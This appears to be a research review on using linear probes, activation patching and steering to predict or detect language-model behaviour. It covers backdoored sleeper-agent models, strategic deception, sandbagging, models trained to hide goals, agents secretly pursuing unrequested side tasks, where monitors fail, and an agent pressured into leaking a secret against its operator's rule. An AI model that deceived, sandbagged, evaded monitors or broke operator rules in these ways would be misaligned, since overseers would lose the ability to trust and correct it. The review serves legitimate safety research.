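The score for a new prompt is v·h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. Neither of the two texts contains a date or code, yet the scores separated coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked for models with other triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour.

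These results surprised the researchers. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts varied most according to whether the prompt contained the trigger. Other prompts differed little along the same direction, so the signal tracked the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. It was strong enough for many directions to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions about plain facts reached up to 0.987. The method found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. Anthropic therefore warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

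This is the clearest case for the view that prediction is enough. The researchers had a working detector before they could explain what it detected. The state they later identified combines a date of 2024 with a request for code. It may represent the insecure code the model is about to write, or it may only be the state that leads the trained network to write it. The experiments read activations without changing them, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the detector would have correctly alerted an operator of one of these models.

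### Deception that nobody trained in

Researchers next tried to detect lies that a model tells because of the situation described in its prompt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, February 2025) introduced a probe for this, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Each training example is an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a simple factual statement. The researchers supply the statements and pair each one with both instructions. The probe learns to identify the instruction from the model's activations during the statement. It ignores the last five tokens, where the activations could show whether the statement is true.

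The probe was trained only on simple facts, but it detected models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging), with an AUROC above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2%.

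Unlike Anthropic's probes, these read activations from the response itself, so they detect deception already under way rather than predict it. We can therefore learn little about initial conditions from their failures, because little computation remains between the state the probe reads and the words of the lie.

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and tested them on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. With the original instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model contradicts known facts under pressure, it was 0.374, so honest responses usually scored higher than deceptive ones. But probes trained and tested on the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the original probe had missed.

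The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to see which affected performance. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, and no other single factor accounted for more than 2.7%. The researchers also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721 across the ten sets. Picking the best type for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the researchers used the test results to pick. On artificial data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

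In one example, a prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions to tell outright lies does not flag it. The original probe also flags many harmless pieces of fiction. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. On this account, the probe reads an ordinary spurious correlate, something that accompanied deception in training but does not accompany it here.

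Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested that diagnosis more directly. They trained a probe on deception in role-playing scenarios, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading test sets, but only 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. For each test set, they searched the first 100 components for a small group that transferred well to that set. These groups averaged 8 to 15 components. A probe restricted to such a group, with weights still learned from role-playing alone, reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging.

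The search used labels from the test sets, so an operator facing an unknown kind of deception could not repeat it. Using a language model to judge which components would generalize, based on examples of each and without those labels, raised the two scores to 0.881 and 0.662.

If the way states lead to deception had changed between the sets, as the rule did in the worked example, weights learned from role-playing should have failed on the components that matter. Instead, they worked once the probe ignored the other components. Spurious correlates explain this more simply than a change in how states lead to deception. This result is not proof, because the search could have discarded components whose role had changed, and Yoo and Skapars did not edit any component to test whether the model uses it.

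In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on Mistral Small 3.1, another open model. About two thirds of the way through the layers, a linear probe scored 0.84 on lies the model was instructed to tell about itself, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. The low score is still informative, because reversing the probe's output would give 0.87. A change in the dynamics could reverse the signal, as the half turn did in the rotating model of motor cortex. The reversal could also occur if the probe had learned to react to dangerous-sounding statements, because the honest answers in this set admit to dangerous knowledge. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A more complex probe that also used products of activations did no better on average.

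Good transfer can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject perfectly detected lies about other subjects, but the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template all the prompts shared.

### False beliefs, reflexes and more training data

Cooney and colleagues asked whether the models in such tests are lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, may have come to believe the claim, or may produce it as a conditioned reflex. Such a reflex resembles an initial condition, in that the prompt leads to the false statement and nothing inside the model marks it as false. In seven existing families of models trained to hide something, they found limited evidence that the models believed their false statements to be false. A probe's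 success or failure on those models is therefore hard to interpret.

The researchers trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states a hidden fact that their answers deny. One model, for example, writes in its reasoning that the user is female but answers that it has no information about the user's gender. On lies requested by a prompt, the detectors that read activations or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, and chance is 0.5. On the 13 trained models, two earlier detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe that the researchers trained on answers to follow-up questions reached 0.65.

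Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors help with an audit even if they respond to something that only accompanies lying, which is close to the view that prediction suffices. The strong hope is that they justify confident claims about what a model believes. The researchers consider the weak hope plausible, but think current methods are far from achieving the strong one.

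In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results on some of the same models after enlarging the training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, and most end with a question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, followed by a yes or a no. To score a new transcript, they often add such a question, score the transcript with each answer, and subtract one score from the other. This removes much of the effect of the transcript's topic.

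They tested the probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it lacks. One type of probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly in mathematics. A simpler method compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the falsehood. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so much of the information was available without reading activations.

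Adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation raised the score for the mathematics model to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal. The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers and 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users. Both readings predict this difference, because with free users a plan may be inactive or the initial condition for the behaviour may be absent. In either case, probing the model with one user can miss what it would do with another.

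Probes trained on the same data also monitored agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed agents to complete an ordinary task and secretly complete a second task that the user had not requested. After each action, they asked whether the agent had done anything outside the user's request and scored the two possible answers. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text, without its reasoning. The probes detected steps that the agent had already taken, so an operator could use them to prevent later steps but not the first one.

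Performance in SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full size of the training set. This would be expected if earlier probes had relied on spurious correlates, since fewer of these hold across 28 sources of lies. But a probe trained on varied data would also learn how internal states lead to lies in more situations, so the improvement does not rule out a dynamical explanation. The contrast with Cooney and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the data either, because the new study also used different probes and scored them differently.

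### New models and long conversations

A probe may also have to keep working when developers replace the model it was trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that Anthropic's directions carried over between backdoored models built from the same base model, but not between different base models. Tsatsos studied four base models and two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and the other distilled, meaning trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes in this study detected harmful requests, not deception.

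In the successors, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The old probe measures only the part of this difference that lies along its own weights. If a rotation by an angle θ were the only change, and both groups of prompts were spread equally in all directions, the old probe would achieve cos θ times the separation that a newly trained probe could. For the distilled models, the predicted ratio is 0.82 to 0.86. The actual ratio was 0.88 to 0.98, and across all eight successors the AUROC changed by between -0.011 and +0.027.

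Thresholds transferred much less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in the training set caught only 19% to 34% in a second set, where such requests had lower scores. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Alarming wording is clearly a spurious correlate here, because it raises the score even when the request is benign.

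The stable AUROC does not show that a probe for coming actions would still work after a change of model, because a harmful request remains harmful whichever model receives it. If further training taught the model to refuse requests it used to fulfil, this probe could give the same score before and after, and the score would then be wrong as a warning of harmful behaviour.

A single conversation can disrupt a probe more than a new model does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They summarized its performance with a margin:

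margin = sum over all questions of [score of the factual answer - score of the non-factual answer]

A negative margin means the probe favours the non-factual answers overall. In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of the real answers, and the margin became negative after a few exchanges. The researchers then added such examples to the training data, so that the probe no longer depended on whether the model was following this instruction. The margin still became negative in a conversation about the model's own consciousness, and in one where the model described spiritual powers and called itself a god. This happened only for questions related to the conversation, while the margin for general questions, such as basic science facts, stayed roughly the same.

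Replaying a scripted conversation had a similar effect to one the model produced itself. When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the role. The margin changed much less after stories that were clearly fiction. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes probably reflect the role a model is playing, not a change in what it knows.

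The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on questions about the spiritual powers. The probe had apparently learned a signal that matches the facts only in ordinary conversations, so it is a poor lie detector. If that signal reflects the answer that suits the model's current role, it could still help predict what the model will say. Whether the signal is a spurious correlate therefore depends partly on what the probe is meant to predict.

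One result looks more like a change in dynamics. When the researchers steered the model before it answered, the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. This would happen if the context changed how later processing used the state. But they steered at different text positions from those the probe had read, and they did not establish what caused the reversals. A more direct test would copy the probed state from one context into another and check whether the model took the same action. If the action changed while the probe's score stayed the same, the cause would lie outside the state that the probe reads.

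### Classifiers that follow a path

If the meaning of a state depends on its context, how the state changes might be more informative than the state itself. Classifiers that use the state's path through the layers do often generalize better than linear probes on one layer.

Damirchi and colleagues' experiments help show how much of this advantage comes from following the changes between layers. Their classifier is a small neural network that processes one layer at a time, going through all the layers for one token before moving to the next. They trained it to recognize correct answers in one set of questions and tested it on eight others. They also trained the same network on the activations themselves. The table gives the average accuracy on those eight sets for Llama 3.1 8B.

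| Training set | Linear probe on one layer | Path of activations | Path of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Both path classifiers beat the linear probe, but using changes clearly beat using activations in only one case. Much of the improvement must therefore come from reading more layers and tokens, or from using a more powerful classifier. Order also mattered. When trained on ARC-Challenge, a network given the same changes without their order reached 73.2%, while a classifier using the path through the layers at only the last token reached 73.7%, about three points better than the linear probe. When trained on ARC-Easy, the classifier using this shorter path did almost as well as the one using the full path.

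These tests concerned correct answers, and others in the same paper concerned toxic language. Manson (2025) claims in *Curved Inference II* that when deception arises naturally in conversation, the shape of the path reveals cases that linear probes cannot detect. Damirchi and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because simple measures such as speed and curvature did not consistently predict correctness.

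Hollinsworth and colleagues provide a closer comparison for sabotage, although their probes do not measure changes between layers. Two of their four designs read six layers and many tokens together, while the other two average separate probes for single layers. On most of the larger models, all four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On the open model Kimi K3, the two designs that read layers together reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for averaged linear probes and 0.94 for averaged small neural networks.

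A path can also run from token to token. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) calculated a probe's score after every token of a model's written reasoning and used the path of the scores to predict whether the final response would be harmful. In 34 combinations of model and data where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, using the path raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average. Part of the gain may come from correcting reversed scores. In one case the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.307, which reversing its output would raise to 0.693, while the path classifier reached 0.802. When the researchers used the method to predict errors and transferred it between two sets of mathematics problems, it brought no gain for five of the seven models. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ordinary probe and the path classifier each caught only about 40% of the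 harmful responses that followed harmless-looking reasoning.

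## Rhymes, answers and tool calls chosen in advance

In most work on deceptive models, researchers only read activations. Other researchers have changed a decoded signal and checked whether the model's choice changed with it. They studied choices that a model may make well before it writes them: the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, the answer at the end of written reasoning, and the tool an agent is about to call.

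### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised until the last word and then picked one that rhymed and made sense.

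The researchers examined the model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" more often, and the words leading up to it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had also made the word "like" more probable, which prepared the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, the edit worked only at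 the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder misses some plans.

A correct rhyme does not show that the model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same opening to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which ended its line with "a crunchy habit". Suppressing the "habit" features did not change the words before the rhyme, and the paper's working hypothesis is that this model improvised.

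Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word is not evidence of planning either. A probe could predict the later output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that task needs no plan. To count as planning, a model must have an internal state that causes the later word and also shapes the text before it. They found short-range planning in Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely when the model had chosen wrongly.

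In couplets, the evidence was weaker. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of the steered line and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it did no better than with the original line. Their analysis suggests that these models write most of the line with little planning, then use the first line to find the sound they need.

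In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, some with only a billion parameters, and found more evidence of planning than Hanna and Ameisen did. They took the second lines of couplets, removed the last word, and asked each model to complete the line without seeing the first. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had favoured it. Weak preparation could explain both results, because it could make the rhyme more likely than chance but still have too small an effect to show in Hanna and Ameisen's comparison.

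### Activation patching

Steering adds a direction the researcher chose, and it can fail because that direction was wrong. Activation patching avoids that choice by copying a whole activation from one run of the model into another. *Where's the Plan?* applies it to couplets. The first line ends in "fright" in one run and "fear" in the other. The researchers copy the activation at some layer and token of the "fear" run into the same place in the "fright" run, then let the model continue. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the model uses something in that activation to choose its rhyme. One patched run ended "and hoped that someone would appear".

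The method does not show which part of the activation mattered. It also needs a control, since any replacement might disrupt the model. In the controls, replacing the activation with zeros, or with an activation from a sentence about the weather, produced almost no rhymes of the other kind.

A probe at the line break could decode the upcoming rhyme in the largest model of each of three families. Patching gave different results. The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one token.

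| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the signal at the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 that effect dropped sharply, and patching the line break redirected the rhyme instead, with a 63% success rate at layer 33 alone. The researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes. The study used only five pairs of first lines, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, but steering with far more data gave the same result for all three families.

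In the Qwen and Llama models, the decodable rhyme at the line break resembles the unused number c in the worked example. The models seem to copy the sound to the line break but later use the last word before the break instead, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen attending back. Patching that word does not reveal a plan in these models, because the word determines the rhyme, and replacing its activation in an early layer is much like changing the prompt.

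### Answers that precede the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that models had chosen before writing out their reasoning. They gave five small Gemma and Qwen models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about someone speaking into an iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the activation at the colon.

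The probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on anachronisms and at least 0.993 on the acceptability of social behaviour. It scored between 0.808 and 0.961 on statements about sports, and did worst on logic puzzles, where it scored between 0.688 and 0.878. Written reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles, so the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing.

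Cox and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction at every token the model wrote. A strong enough push in any direction can damage a model, and a model reduced to guessing would change about half of its yes-or-no answers. So they also steered along random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's. These changed many answers too, and the rate levelled off near 50%. The probe's direction changed more answers in every combination of model and task, and the gap was widest in the larger models.

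The written reasoning often changed to match the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. Others stated the correct facts but drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that a model must still be able to reason to invent support for an answer, so the steering must have changed the answer and not merely damaged the model. Their data only partly support this argument. They used a language model to classify the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 changed answers. It classified 108 as combining false premises with a conclusion that did not follow, and only 47 as having false premises that supported the new answer.

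Steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so some of the effect may be a direct push towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have edited an earlier commitment. They also doubt that the direction represents the answer itself. When they translated the anachronism direction into vocabulary, they got words such as "impossible". They think the probe reads a general concept, such as implausibility, that determines the answer in context. Such a state would both represent something about the question and serve as an initial condition for the answer.

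Even a nearly perfect early prediction could become wrong later. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed. The activation at the colon was the same as before, so a monitor that read only that activation would have missed these changes.

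GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason at length, gave a different result. Probes could predict its answers about anachronisms before it began reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering changed hardly more answers than steering in a random direction did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on their written reasoning and less on their initial leaning towards an answer. The steering method may also have been unsuitable for this model. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left it out of their steering experiments because they thought its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, needs a different steering technique.

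### Whether to call a tool, and which one

In their main experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the choice between calling a tool and replying without one, which is closer to an agent's actions. They tested two models that reason before acting, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and dataset and above 0.90 in the other.

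The probes became much less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but were almost perfect by the end. Each position had its own probe, so the dip cannot come from applying an old probe to a signal that has since rotated, as it could in the motor cortex. The decision may have become less certain, or the newest token's activation may have held less information about it. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, so a weak signal at the newest one does not show that the model has discarded its initial decision. In more than 80% of cases, the probes decoded the same decision before the reasoning as at the end.

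To test whether the early signal affected the model's decisions, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before other replies. They added or subtracted this difference while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest settings.

| Model | Requests | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
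|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific. But the rates varied widely even when the decision was easy to decode, as it was in all four cases, so a good AUROC did not predict how well an edit would work.

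In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Normally, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. After steering, it reasons that the user might want the song and that it has only the volume tool, so it should set the volume to 100. Such rationalization was common. Two language models judged the calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call and agreed on the classification of 58. In 53 of these, the reasoning included invented facts or intentions that supported the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Someone reading only the text would not have learned that steering had caused these calls.

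In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model calls by editing its activations. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the activations at the end of a few requests that needed it. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering direction, then added it once, at the last token of a new prompt. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56 to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases, and random directions switched at most three pairs.

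These rates are not directly comparable with those for the decision to call a tool. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, the prompt stopped where the tool's name belonged, so no reasoning came between the edit and the choice. The researchers also steered in the last layer, where an edit can only change the scores for the first token of the name. They therefore could not switch a call from get_weather to get_news, because both names begin with the same token. Writing the first token of the intended name worked at least as well as steering.

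In the middle layers, the steering direction switched more calls than a direction that only raised the score of the tool's name. When Wu and colleagues removed every part of the steering direction that acted directly on the names, 92 to 100% of the switches remained at the most informative middle layers, but almost none remained in the last layer. Part of the selection therefore happens before the model settles on a name.

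It is less clear whether the same activations reveal the model's own choice. A separate text encoder that saw only the user's request identified the required tool about as well as the activations did. To separate the request from the choice, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's call even though the request stayed the same. In those cases, the last-layer reading for Gemma 3 4B matched the model's actual call 172 times and its call under the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, the two counts were equal, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were 92 and 80, too close to pass the test the researchers had set in advance. No model passed in the middle layers.

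### Directions for reading and for editing

Two common formulas show why the best direction for reading a variable can be a poor one for editing it:

d = μ₊ - μ₋

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ - μ₋)

Here μ₊ is the average activation in cases with the behaviour and μ₋ is the average in cases without it. The difference of means, d, points from one average to the other. The covariance-corrected classifier, w, also uses Σ, a table of how much each entry varies within the two groups and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shifts weight from noisy entries to steady ones.

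Suppose an activation has just two entries, which vary independently. The behaviour raises the first by 10 on average and the second by 0.1, and their standard deviations are also 10 and 0.1. Each entry then separates the groups equally well. The difference of means is (10, 0.1), which lies almost entirely along the first entry. The variances are 100 and 0.01, so the corrected classifier is

w = (10/100, 0.1/0.01) = (0.1, 10)

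which lies almost entirely along the second. The two directions are about 89 degrees apart. If the entries follow normal distributions, w achieves an AUROC of 0.84 and d only 0.76, so w is the better probe.

The order reverses for editing, where d works better than w. Adding d raises each entry by the amount that normally distinguishes the groups, so it has a suitable effect whichever entry the network uses. Adding w, which has the same length, raises the first entry by only a hundredth of its standard deviation and the second by a hundred times its standard deviation. This does almost nothing if the network uses the first entry, but if it uses the second, the activation lands far outside its normal range and the output may break down.

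Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found nearly the same geometry in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. They studied whether it follows the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. The angle between the two kinds of direction again averaged about 89 degrees. The corrected classifier predicted whom the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.97, against 0.81 for the difference of means. Part of that accuracy needed no activations, because the type of conflict and the style of the prompt alone gave 0.80.

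Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of usable responses to four kinds of conflict. Steering with the corrected classifier raised this only to 15.6%. The researchers then trained an ordinary probe on each kind of conflict, and steering with the average of the four directions raised it to 53.0%. Averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict and kept what they shared. These results show that a very good probe can steer a model poorly. They don't show whether the simpler difference of means would have steered it better, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not report that test.

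Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which components of a truth probe matter to the model's answers. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely, divided its activations into features, and compared the features that counted most in the probe with those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

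By contrast, the probe's own score shifted about five times as much when Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that mattered only to the probe as when they removed the shared ones. An operator who judged the edits by that score would therefore have preferred the less effective one.

A feature's label can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to stand for "green" and were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, reversing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

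Looking at what a feature feeds into may therefore help researchers choose what to edit. Anthropic tested this on ten groups of similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer. A language model ranked the features in each group, and Anthropic scored the rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. The score improved from 0.457 to 0.381 when the model also saw the later features. Anthropic calls this result preliminary, and the improved score is still closer to chance than to perfect.

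### What an edit can show

A decoded signal can still be a representation even if editing it doesn't change the model's output. The colour-code feature, for example, represents something the model uses, though not when it answers a question about grass. An edit can also fail because it targets the wrong token, layer or direction, or because the model recovers the information from the prompt.

An edit may also be too weak to change anything. *Representation Without Control* decoded whether a gain or loss was settled or still open in Gemma 3 4B, then steered along that direction while the model chose how much to bet. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. The researchers also asked the model directly whether the outcome was settled, and steering along a closely related direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. If an edit barely changes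 the model's answer to that question, its failure to change bets is weak evidence that the model ignores this information when betting.

But if the researchers had ruled out all of these problems and the edit still failed, that would count against both readings of the signal, since an initial condition and a representation in the strict sense both have to influence the action. The signal would more likely be a by-product of whatever causes the action, like the copied rhyme at the line break in Qwen. It could still count as a representation in the loosest sense.

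A successful edit has the opposite weakness, because both readings predict it. Throwing a ball at a different angle also changes where it lands. Steering a tool call in the last layer succeeds just by favouring one word over another. Success also doesn't confirm that the probe is labelled correctly. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, removing the features shared with the truth probe pushed the model towards saying "false", whatever the facts were. It changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and the answers did not become more accurate.

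Changes in the steps before the action are better evidence of a plan, provided the edit is brief. Lindsey and colleagues edited features at the line break, and the model then wrote different lines that led to the injected word. One line described a meadow and ended in "verdant green", and another described shelves of stories and ended in "vibrant and green". Different routes to the same outcome are evidence of a plan, as in the example of the agent that deletes a file.

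The reasons the model invented in the experiments on answers and tool calls look like similar preparation. But in those experiments the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering could have pushed each sentence towards the new choice separately. Steering only at the end of the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still gave reasons for the new choice after the steering stopped, the edited state would look more like a plan.

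### When the monitor only reads

A monitor that only reads a model's representations can still use a signal that fails an edit test. The early signal in GPT-OSS 20B predicted answers about anachronisms well even though steering along it had little effect, so a monitor could have used it on similar questions.

If an edit lowers the probe's score but leaves the action unchanged, the model can act without the signal the probe reads. This gives developers a specific reason to test for evasion. It does not prove that a prompt or further training could produce the same state, because researchers can set activations to values that no input would cause.

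A monitor can pass an edit test and still be unreliable. Steering worked on the smaller models that Cox and colleagues tested, but misleading reasoning later reversed most of those models' answers about anachronisms. Unexpected tool results can interrupt an agent in a similar way. Repeating the reading after each new input may help this kind of monitor more than establishing that the first signal was causal.

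Developers also need to know whether they can learn anything from activations that they couldn't learn from the prompt. Wu and colleagues used their tool averages to flag calls that were likely to be wrong, and on BFCL the flags had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.79 in three models. But nearly all the errors came from lists in which at least two tools had example requests. Checking only whether a list met that condition, which requires no access to the model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the activation-based flags had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63.

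## An agent pressed to reveal a secret

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested whether a probe can predict that an AI agent is about to break its operator's rule, and whether the agent's activations reveal more than its conversation. The agent holds a secret that its operator told it never to share, and another agent keeps asking for it. Sometimes the agent refuses to the end, and sometimes it gives in after refusing for several rounds. The same model under the same rule produces both outcomes, and the probe has to tell them apart before the agent writes anything.

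### The setting

The agent under test, called the target, works in a simulated office, where it must read a configuration file and write a short status report. The file contains a random string that stands for something sensitive, such as an access token or a reserve price. A rule tells the target to keep the string in that file and warns that the operator will learn of any disclosure. Without a rule, the models revealed the string in the first round or two, which left nothing to predict.

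The other agent, the peer, runs on a different language model. It needs the string for its own work, but it cannot open the file and has not seen the rule. It asks for the string over a shared team channel, for up to 20 rounds. In each round the target makes one or more calls, each a single run of its model that ends in a reply or an action such as writing a file.

In one episode, the target read an access token in the first round and refused to share it for the next four, declining even to confirm how the token began. In the sixth round, the peer described the request as a standard handoff between two AI agents, and the target posted the token. In another episode, the target kept refusing until the peer gave up in round 15.

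Most of the experiments used Qwen3-32B with its written reasoning switched off. When the peer asked for the string, the model leaked it in 66 of 152 development episodes (those used to build the probe). It never leaked the string when the peer asked only for ordinary task details. A call counts as a leak if its output contains the complete string, in a message or a file, so a simple text search can label every call.

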